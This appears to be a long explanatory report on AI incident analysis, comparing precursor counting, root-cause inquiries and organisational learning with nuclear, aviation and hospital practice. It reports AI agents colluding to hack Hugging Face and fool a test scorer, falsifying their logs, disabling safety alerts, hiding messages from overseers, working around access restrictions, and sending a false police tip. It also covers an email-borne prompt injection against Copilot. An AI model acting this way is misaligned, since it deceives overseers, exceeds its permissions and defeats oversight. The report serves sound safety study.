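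A low injury rate can even mislead. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later found that the company had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refining processes were safe. Workers were having fewer slips and cuts, but the faults that lead to explosions went uncorrected.

The triangle counts all small events alike, whereas the NRC asks how many further failures would have turned each one into a disaster. Most AIID entries lie on no obvious path to a loss of control, so it would be a mistake to apply the triangle to AI and treat the database's yearly total as a warning of catastrophe. If lawyers stopped filing citations invented by AI, for example, the total would fall but the risk of losing control would not. An AI agent that copies a password it was not supposed to have is a much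 better candidate for a precursor, even if it harms nobody and never appears in the news.

### What earlier records of AI agents had shown

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had begun collecting candidates of this kind before the most serious incidents of 2026. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR grades each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. The grades are higher when people would have needed more oversight to catch or stop the agent. This is similar to the NRC asking how many defences remained, but the grades do not give a probability.

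Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from their logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring, where developers used it, could have caught all the cases.

By the 3/n rule, a clean record over 44 cases only limits the chance of such an act to about 7% per case. Even that assumes a fair sample, which METR's was not. Its staff picked 18 of the cases because they looked interesting, from more than 100 in their own tests where they had caught a model cheating. Most of the rest came from what Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen to publish. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

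METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used these cases, along with confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to assess the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

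### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People who know the incident well disagree about what it implies about the probability of a worse incident.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, came away more worried. More than a thousand agents that were meant to be isolated had found ways to communicate, whereas Cotra had expected to find a few that had escaped separately to steal the answers. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the group. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) recounts that after the agents had the answers, they turned to manipulating the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Some also tried to falsify the records of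 what they had done.

Cotra's argument draws on the trend as well as the event. Six months earlier, the typical case was a single agent that edited a test so that it would pass. Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company, and that they would probably be capable of it within about six months. Cotra also thinks such a deployment could plausibly lead to a takeover, but did not predict one within that time.

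Mills reports that some people at OpenAI see the break-in as a one-off and expect later incidents to be less severe, because the company has improved its controls and the test was unusual. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* supports the second reason. The agents ran without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI puts on its products, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside organisations' tests. Many security experts say that basic precautions would have stopped much of this.

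The NRC's approach helps to locate the disagreement. A serious loss of control needs at least three things to go wrong:

P(disaster) = P(agents attempt it) × P(safeguards fail) × P(nobody stops them in time)

Cotra's evidence mostly concerns the first factor. OpenAI's defence mostly concerns the second, since a test with the safeguards switched off shows little about how well they work when they are on. Suppose, for illustration, that someone had estimated the three factors for a year of heavy use at 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, which gives a product of 1 in 4,000. If the incident persuades them that a serious attempt is ten times as likely, the product rises to 1 in 400. Someone who thinks the agents behaved this way only because of the test would leave it at 1 in 4,000.

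The third factor deserves more attention. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. That delay was a failure of the people and tools watching the agents, and the missing product safeguards do not explain it.

Later disclosures suggest that the break-in was not a one-off. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that searched public code for leaked access keys, hid mistakes during training and used an internal software store as a message board. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, nine months before the break-in. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened and disabled alerts on a system that monitors misbehaviour (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal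 Safety Alerts*, 2026). This was close to the step that METR had not found in any of its 44 cases. It happened during two coding tasks, so the peculiarities of a hacking test cannot explain it, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation either.

The prediction that future incidents will be less severe is still unresolved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in the most severe incident the company had seen. But the six cases disclosed in September mostly show what models had done before the new controls, so we can't use them to judge whether those controls work. A fair test would need data on incidents after the changes and on how much the agents were used.

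On present evidence, the incidents should raise estimates of the chance that agents will attempt something serious. How much they should raise estimates of the chance of disaster depends on how often safeguards fail, which outsiders do not know, and on whether the three factors are independent. An agent able to organise a large attempt is probably also better than average at getting past safeguards and at hiding from the staff who might stop it. If so, multiplying three separate guesses gives too low an answer.

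### Why new abilities weaken the forecast

Nuclear analysts can reuse old data because reactors change slowly. Hunter reports that no new ways for components to fail emerged in the ten years to 2024. A generator's failure in 2015 is therefore good evidence about a similar generator in 2024.

AI agents change within months, and each change leaves fewer past incidents that are useful for forecasting. If only the latest 30 incidents involve agents like the next ones, the 3/n limit is 10%, even if the database holds thousands of older incidents. Cotra made a related point to Axios, calling a focus on secure test environments a "losing battle". A company can fix the holes that one generation of agents found, but if the next generation is more capable and has the same motives, it will look for others. The executives Mills interviewed also said that agents often get past guardrails with techniques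 no human had thought of.

New abilities can also remove a limit that kept earlier failures small. METR found that the agents of early 2026 could not sustain a rogue deployment. A later agent with the same tendency to overreach could do much more damage if it could copy itself and stay hidden, and the older incident counts would not reflect that change. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues more generally that the lack of significant damage so far does not guarantee the same in the future.

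### What a precursor count for AI would need

Some warnings came before the July break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several cases in which models had exploited security flaws or left their test environments and OpenAI had failed to act. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as conceding that some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were. Nobody has published how many of the tens of thousands of episodes that Mills reported resembled the ones in May and June, or how often such an episode leads to anything worse. These figures matter because a warning sign is of little use if it also appears very often when no disaster follows.

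The NRC deals with this by screening every report against the same criteria, which it can do because it receives nearly all of them. Its inspectors work permanently at each plant, and Sattison calls compliance with the reporting law virtually absolute. AI has nothing comparable. OpenAI announced a procedure in September 2026 that lets any employee flag a case, and the company aims to publish the simplest ones within six business days. That should produce more reports, but OpenAI decides which cases qualify, and other developers may decide differently. A usable count would also need a measure of exposure, such as the number of runs in which an agent could have misbehaved.

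Analysts would then need to model how an episode could grow into a disaster and which defences it would have to get past. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and, for the worst ones, to establish which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The question of whether the agent would have gone further corresponds to the NRC's conditional probability.

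AI researchers have one advantage over nuclear engineers, who cannot repeat a reactor fault a thousand times to see how often it ends in core damage. A researcher with access to the model can run an agent through the same situation as often as the budget allows, adding or removing one safeguard at a time. If the agent never got past a safeguard in 10,000 runs, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.03% on its chance of getting past the safeguard in that situation. That limit would apply only to that model and to circumstances the researchers had thought to include.

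Events that fit no existing model may matter most. When analysts cannot place a noteworthy event on any known accident path, Sattison treats it as a sign that the risk model may be inadequate. The agents' message boards are an example. An analyst who assumed that a thousand agents were isolated would have treated their failures as independent and multiplied the probabilities, as one does for two generators. Once the agents can share what they learn, all of them can use a weakness that one finds, and counts of earlier incidents could not have shown how far off the calculation would be.

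## What can be learned from investigating a single incident?

To stop an incident from happening again, engineers need to know why it happened, which they cannot learn from incident counts. They need a root-cause analysis, an investigation that traces the incident to the technical and organisational conditions that produced it. Despite the name, investigators usually find several causes.

### How a root-cause analysis works

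Investigators secure the evidence before logs expire or somebody updates the system, then put together a timeline. At each point where events could have gone differently, they list the possible explanations, work out what traces each would have left, and look for those traces. Where they can, they also recreate the incident with one condition changed. If the incident no longer happens, that condition was probably one of the causes. They then recommend repairs, and someone checks later whether the repairs worked.

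Investigators can find it hard to know when to stop looking for causes. Suppose a delivery robot drives into a pond because its map was out of date. A new map would fix the problem for that robot. But if the investigators ask why the map was old, they may find that the company had stopped updating its maps of quiet suburbs, which puts every robot there at risk.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this kind of analysis to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers. They sort causes into three groups:

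- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools).
- **Contextual factors** belong to the occasion, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
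- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead directly to the incident. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do, and they accept that the groups overlap. Sorting causes this way is useful mainly because different people can act on different causes. For example, if a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending a user's private information to a stranger, the developer can improve the filter on what the agent reads, and whoever runs the agent can block the page.

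### An error in a patient's notes

The AI scribe that reportedly added psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's medical record is a simple case to practise on. A scribe is barely an agent, but the same reasoning applies. Here are five hypothetical explanations for the false statement:

| Possible explanation | Type of cause | Record that would reveal it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
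| The recording was muffled and the software misheard a word | Contextual | The audio and the raw transcript | A better microphone |
| The patient mentioned cooking with mushrooms and the model took this for drug use | Cognitive | The transcript, the finished note and the model's reasoning trace | More testing on ambiguous remarks |
| The model had instructions to fill in every field, including drug use | System | The system prompt | Permission to leave fields blank |
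| The scaffolding mixed in text from another patient's visit | System | Logs from each component | A correction to the code |
| A recent update had made the model worse at summarising | System | The version number and change log | A return to the old version |

Ezell and colleagues group the records that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. Information about tools matters much more for an agent that shops or writes code than for an AI scribe. An investigator would need to know which tools the agent had, what permissions they carried, what errors they returned and, for a shopping agent, what was in the cart before and after it acted.

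Investigators can identify a contextual factor from a user's request, but to identify a cognitive error they need the agent's actions or its reasoning trace, the written working that many models produce before they act. A reasoning trace is imperfect evidence because it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

The developer could then test an explanation by running the same recording through the same version of the software 100 times with the original instructions and 100 times with instructions that let the model leave fields blank. If the mushrooms appear in 40 notes with the original instructions and in only one with the new ones, the original instructions were a cause. If they appear in about 40 notes either way, something else caused the error. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a rarer error that occurs once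 in 1,000 runs.

The table leaves out one possible cause, which is that nobody read the note before it went into the patient's record. An investigator would ask whether that happened and, if so, whether the clinic had left the doctor time to read it. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, in which two of the four levels cover supervision and the wider organisation. Their own framework has no separate group for either, which is a serious gap because AI companies were slow to notice both of the 2026 incidents described below.

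### What a news-based entry leaves out

Newspapers rarely obtain system prompts, component logs or reasoning traces. A reporter can get the false sentence and the patient's account of it, but all five explanations are consistent with that sentence. A database entry based on the report therefore can't show which explanation is correct, however carefully an editor writes it.

The labels in an incident database can be too broad to show what needs fixing. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle that did similar harm. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database could easily give both crashes the same labels for harm and technical cause, although engineers would have to fix different things.

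Some entries name a cause. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes break-ins at three organisations to "misconfigured test environments". Investigators doing a root-cause analysis would start from that phrase and ask who configured the environments, why no check caught the mistake, and what the models did once they had reached a real system. Software wrote the entry from news articles, so it can include only what the journalists found out.

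Technical advisories can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public documents whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer labelling of outside text might prevent the first kind of failure but would do little to prevent the second.

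Full access to records helps investigators but doesn't guarantee that they will find the cause. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, the company had all the records but could offer only a hypothesis. It suspected that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but had done harm in combination.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated to break into Hugging Face. They were supposed to be working separately on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym.

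OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

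Three accounts followed. Hugging Face published a post-mortem on 29 July, with code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page report the same day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The inquiry was limited to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own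 infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. The company also limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. A private version had more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the excerpts they could not quote.

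OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 long transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Three people couldn't read all of this in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second analyst suggested that the first had been too harsh.

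The data also omitted a small share of the agents' activity, and some agents had tampered with the records of their actions. The investigators found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

### What the investigators found, and what they could not

About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers without doing the exercises. They believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

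The agents were wrong about the scorer, since as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on the check they feared. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this was a cognitive error, the one closest to the attack. But correcting it would have been a poor fix. If the agents had known that nobody would check, they would presumably have handed in the answers, and OpenAI might have recorded an excellent score without noticing the cheating.

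A contextual factor is a better candidate for repair. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI had given the agents far more computing effort to spend on them than its customers get. Forlini reports OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%, about four times the share expected if they had discussed all tasks equally. This is consistent with the idea that impossible tasks led the agents to cheat, but doesn't prove it, because an agent with a hard task also runs for longer and has more time to talk.

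A controlled test would involve giving similar agents solvable tasks and checking whether they still cheated. The investigators could not run this test on the research prototype mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either.

The system factors are the least clear. OpenAI's report found that unintended communication between agents rose sharply during training, which suggests that the causes go back well before July. The outside inquiry could not trace them back that far. It also left open whether the same agents would have gone further in slightly different circumstances, and it did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Forlini adds that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether the wording encouraged them.

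Critics objected that the terms were far too narrow. The investigators could study only one week of a longer series of events, they had no access to the main model, and OpenAI decided what they could publish and whether to invite them back. Some concluded that OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an independent inquiry without submitting to one.

The investigators partly conceded this, writing that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stood by their conclusions. They also credited OpenAI with inviting them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

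The criticism applies more to the report's account of causes than to its account of events. The report is good evidence of what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, because three outsiders had unredacted transcripts and some of the findings embarrassed OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's training produced agents that would behave this way, which is what other developers most need to know.

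### The false police tip

Anthropic's staff began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July 2026, then widened the search to other runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the findings, which include cases where models worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and one where a model sent a false tip to the police.

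Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the details. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page that was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to detectives.

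The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic says the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though the company adds that further analysis may change its view.

The gap in the instructions is a contextual factor. A new rule against submitting forms would close it, but would not have stopped the models that got around fees and access tokens. Anthropic traces most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", a tendency to work around an obstacle instead of stopping. If that is right, there is also a system factor, and adding more prohibitions won't remove it.

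Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ), and they criticised the delay (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The company still had the transcript because the tip came from its own test. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, unless it had detected a breach of its rules. If a customer's agent had sent the tip under that policy, Anthropic could have deleted the transcript six weeks before 28 September.

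Anthropic changed much more than the wording of the instructions. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built software that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the report. That result is encouraging but limited, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A better test would use cases the designers had not seen.

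Rijo points out that the report also omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed, so readers can't tell whether the false tip was a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-ten-million event. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but publishing the total number of transcripts would not have exposed anyone.

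### Compared with an air-accident inquiry

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. It is a government agency, separate from the airlines, the manufacturers and the regulator that certifies aircraft.

| | NTSB inquiry | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Anthropic on the police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Legal power to demand records and testimony | Whatever OpenAI agreed to share | Full, but for company staff only |
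| Independence | Government agency | Unpaid outsiders who need the company's consent | None |
| Published findings | The board decides what caused the accident and publishes its report | 91 pages, subject to OpenAI's redactions | The company's own report, without totals |
| Follow-up | Public recommendations, whose progress the board tracks | OpenAI's fixes were out of scope | The company says it will report new cases |

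The NTSB depends on airlines and manufacturers to take part in its inquiries because they know the aircraft best, so METR's reliance on OpenAI's staff was not a flaw in itself. But a manufacturer can't set the dates an air inquiry covers or delete passages from its report. Aviation also keeps some evidence private. American law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, although it publishes the relevant parts of the transcripts. NTSB investigators have one large advantage, which is that they rarely have to check for the kind of tampering that an AI model may be able to do to its own logs.

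AI investigations can be much faster than air accident inquiries. METR published its findings 44 days after the end of the period it studied, while a major air inquiry often takes more than a year. Speed matters when companies replace their models every few months, because even a thorough report on a retired model may come too late to help. Aviation investigators publish preliminary facts within weeks and the full analysis later, and AI investigators could do the same.

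Outside scrutiny can improve a company's own search before the outsiders reach any conclusions. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins in the OECD entry. In August, while collecting material for METR's planned investigation of those incidents, its staff found a batch of transcripts that the scan had missed. SecurityWeek reports that the batch contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

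Follow-up is the weakest point of both AI investigations. The NTSB can't order changes, but it publishes its recommendations and keeps a public record of who has acted on them. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a comparable role. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, who welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it underlined the need for credible third-party verification. For example, an outside tester could try Anthropic's blocking software on situations its engineers had never seen and publish how often it failed to block them.

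## Do organisations learn from failures, their own and others'?

An investigation can identify the right causes and still prevent nothing if people act only on the most obvious one. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002), a study of how airlines learn, includes an account by an executive at an American airline that had two accidents within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the second, mechanics dealing with a warning light forgot to put covers back on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline's managers examined the two accidents together, rather than just disciplining the pilot and retraining the mechanics, and saw that everyone had been in a hurry because the airline put so much weight on leaving on time.

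Management researchers call it single-loop learning when an organisation corrects a fault but keeps the practice that produced it. In double-loop learning, it changes the practice too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The school's supplier could retrain the detector on more pictures of snacks, which would be single-loop learning. It would be double-loop learning if the school also required a person to confirm each alarm before armed police respond, which would help with false alarms caused by any object.

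A public database depends on organisations learning from each other's failures, which is harder than learning from their own. Haunschild and Sullivan mention the Air France Concorde that crashed in 2000. Investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them.

### Rockets, airlines and surgeons

The best-known evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from spaceflight. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) covers more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to a summary in strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with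 34% of what they had learned from a success. At the same rates, they would keep about 70% of what they learned from a failure after three years, and 4% of what they learned from a success. Madsen and Desai could not observe knowledge directly, so they inferred these figures from how quickly the statistical effect of past launches faded.

They also found that organisations learned little from near misses. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission went ahead, and NASA barely investigated. The next year foam struck Columbia. The shuttle was destroyed, its crew of seven died, and the inquiry recommended 29 changes. Desai says NASA responded differently because it regarded the first flight as a success (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*,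 2010).

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments in which people judged the manager of a fictional space mission. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped disaster by luck almost as highly as one whose mission had gone well, and much higher than one whose mission had failed, although the manager had made the same decisions each time. Readers of a near-miss database may therefore wrongly conclude that the safeguards worked, unless each entry explains how much of the outcome was luck.

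Haunschild and Sullivan asked which failures teach the most. They followed 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997, a period with 1,346 accidents and incidents, and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance. They then measured how varied each airline's recent causes were:

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose last four causes were all pilot errors scores 0, and one with four different causes scores 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4).

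Airlines with more varied failures improved more. The average was about 4.1 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes across an airline's recent events was associated with 1.66 fewer, while the same increase in the number of recent events was associated with only about 0.2 fewer. Haunschild and Sullivan think that an airline with a string of similar accidents tends to blame the pilot, while one with dissimilar accidents has to look for deeper causes, as in the story of the hurried departures. Their data are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because accident reports don't show what managers discussed.

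They also found that past failures of a given type did not reduce later failures of the same type, except among events with a single cause. This gives less reason to hope that a catalogue of failures will prevent repeats. Searching a database for a matching incident may therefore help engineers most when the failure is simple. For more complicated failures, engineers may do better to read a varied set of cases and look for the practice that connects them.

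The airlines also differed in whose failures seemed to help them. Specialists, which flew one or a few types of aircraft, improved after varied failures of their own. The major carriers did not, but their rates fell as the whole industry accumulated miles. Haunschild and Sullivan interpret this as learning from others. But industry miles also rise alongside better technology and stricter rules, so the correlation is weak evidence that the major carriers were studying one another's accidents.

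Individuals may learn differently from organisations. Researchers followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years and 6,516 operations of a new, less invasive kind. About 3% of the patients died in hospital. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, an increase of one standard deviation in deaths among a surgeon's own past patients was associated with a 76% decline in performance, while the same increase in successes was associated with a 46% improvement. Deaths among colleagues' patients at the same hospital were associated with a 37.5% improvement, although the evidence for that was weaker. The researchers suggest that people blame their own failures on bad luck but see other people's as mistakes they can avoid. Some surgeons may also have taken on patients who were riskier in ways the records did not capture.

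These results conflict less than they seem to. A hospital can learn from a death even if the surgeon responsible does not, because the surgeon's colleagues respond to it. Deaths at other hospitals had no measurable effect, which is the most important finding for a shared database. Surgeons seem to have learned from colleagues' failures at their own hospital, where they could ask what had happened. A database entry written from a news story doesn't give readers that opportunity.

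### Learning in random data

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a more basic problem with much of this research: the standard method can show learning where there is none. The method estimates the chance of failure from running totals of an organisation's past successes and failures. The researchers simulated 1,000 operations, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. When they applied the method to many such datasets, they usually found a statistically significant effect of past failures.

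Suppose a surgeon's 50th and 150th patients die by chance. Up to the first death, the surgeon has no past failures, and the only operation that fails is the last, when the total of past successes is highest. The same pattern occurs between the first death and the second. Within each stretch, accumulated success seems to lead to failure, so the model estimates that past successes raise the risk. But the surgeon's overall risk hasn't risen, so the model offsets that estimate with another, that past failures reduce the risk. The usual significance tests are also unreliable for running totals like these, because chance differences build up instead of cancelling out.

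The paper lists the launch, airline and surgeon studies among those with similar designs, though it did not rerun any of them. The launch study is the most vulnerable, because its main result is the one the flaw would produce. The airline study's result about variety may be more reliable, because it uses a three-year window instead of running totals. The bias is an unlikely explanation for the finding that surgeons do worse after their own failures, because it would push the result in the opposite direction.

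The researchers then used a more reliable method on data from 111,719 American liver transplants to test whether a patient's death within a day of surgery affected the outcomes of the centre's next operations. If anything, the next patient was more likely to die, with a risk about 70% above normal, though the margin of error was wide. Deaths further back made no difference. This test would detect a team being more careful the following week, but it could easily miss the effect of a hospital spending six months rewriting its procedures, which is closer to what people hope an incident database will lead to.

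Outside pressure may matter as much as an organisation's own willingness to learn. *No Firm Is an Island* studied large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011 and found that how fast they learned from failure depended on how strongly industry-level bodies monitored them. Such bodies do more than publish lists of failures.

### What hospitals do with their reports

Hospitals have run incident-reporting systems for decades, partly in imitation of aviation. In *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (2015), Charitini Stavropoulou, Carole Doherty and Paul Tosey reviewed 43 studies of these systems. They found some evidence of single-loop learning, such as a ward changing a procedure after a report, but little that patients' outcomes improved or that managers dealt with the deeper conditions behind errors. They found even less evidence of double-loop learning,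 in which an organisation revises the assumptions behind its procedures. The lack of evidence is partly a gap in the research, because a new procedure is much easier to document than its effect on patients.

Carl Macrae argues in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that hospitals collect too many reports and investigate too few. If staff at a hypothetical hospital file 6,000 reports a year, and its two investigators each need three weeks for a proper inquiry, they will complete about 32 inquiries a year, or one for every 190 reports. The other reports might be counted, but nobody will find out what caused the incidents. A hospital can have this problem and still miss most harm, as hospitals did in the comparison where voluntary reports caught about 1% of adverse events.

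Large volumes of reports may also make people slower to act. Medical Xpress' *Judgement bias in medical device recall decisions* (2017) describes research on how medical device makers respond to user reports. When the reports contained much noise relative to useful information, companies were more likely to under-react. This is a correlation, and ambiguous problems may cause both noisier reports and slower recalls.

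Aviation's experience suggests that a reporting system can be useful even when it collects a very large number of reports. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) say that the American Aviation Safety Reporting System has more than a million confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and others. They consider its detailed classification a model for finding underlying causes. Aviation also has the NTSB to investigate accidents, so it can collect reports widely and still investigate in depth. The reply to Macrae is therefore that hospitals should spend more on analysis, which is compatible with much of the original complaint.

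However, aviation has an advantage that money can't easily buy. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) points out that an air crash kills many people at once and in public, and the crew may be among them. Preventable hospital deaths happen one patient at a time, usually without press attention. Most AI harms resemble hospital deaths in this respect, and the developer is almost never among the victims.

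Companies can make some use of a noisy public record of other firms' failures. In *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events*, Maslach, Branzei and colleagues studied how medical device makers use MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of adverse events. Managers said they heard about competitors' serious accidents from sales staff and personal contacts, and used the database to understand how a type of device can fail and what risks come with it. The researchers also found signs that firms' own adverse events fell in response to other firms' reports, even among 13 large companies that mostly made different products. But they measured failures by the reports that companies filed, so some of the fall could be a change in reporting.

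This is probably a realistic use for AI incident databases as well. A company that makes AI scribes will hear about a rival's disaster without the AIID, but it could use a hundred short entries to list the ways scribes go wrong, as long as the entries describe the failures well enough. Turri and Dzombak found that AI databases mostly recorded visible features, such as sector and place, and little about causes. They add that many industrial failures come from a faulty part that many companies use, whereas past AI failures have tended to be specific to one system and its setting. That may be changing now that thousands of products run on the same few models.

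### What developers expect and what goes wrong

One way to look for learning in AI is to compare the risks that developers write down with the harms that happen. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Pooja Rao and colleagues (2025) extracted about 3,000 distinct risks from nearly 460,000 model cards, the documentation that developers publish alongside models on Hugging Face, and compared them with real cases in the AIID. The developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incident record.

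So the people who write model cards don't seem to draw much on incidents, though they may know about them. A developer may regard fraud as the fraudster's responsibility, and many scams use commercial products whose makers describe risks outside model cards. The AIID's mix of harms also reflects what newspapers cover. Even a perfect match between model cards and incidents would show only that developers had mentioned the risks, not that they had reduced them.

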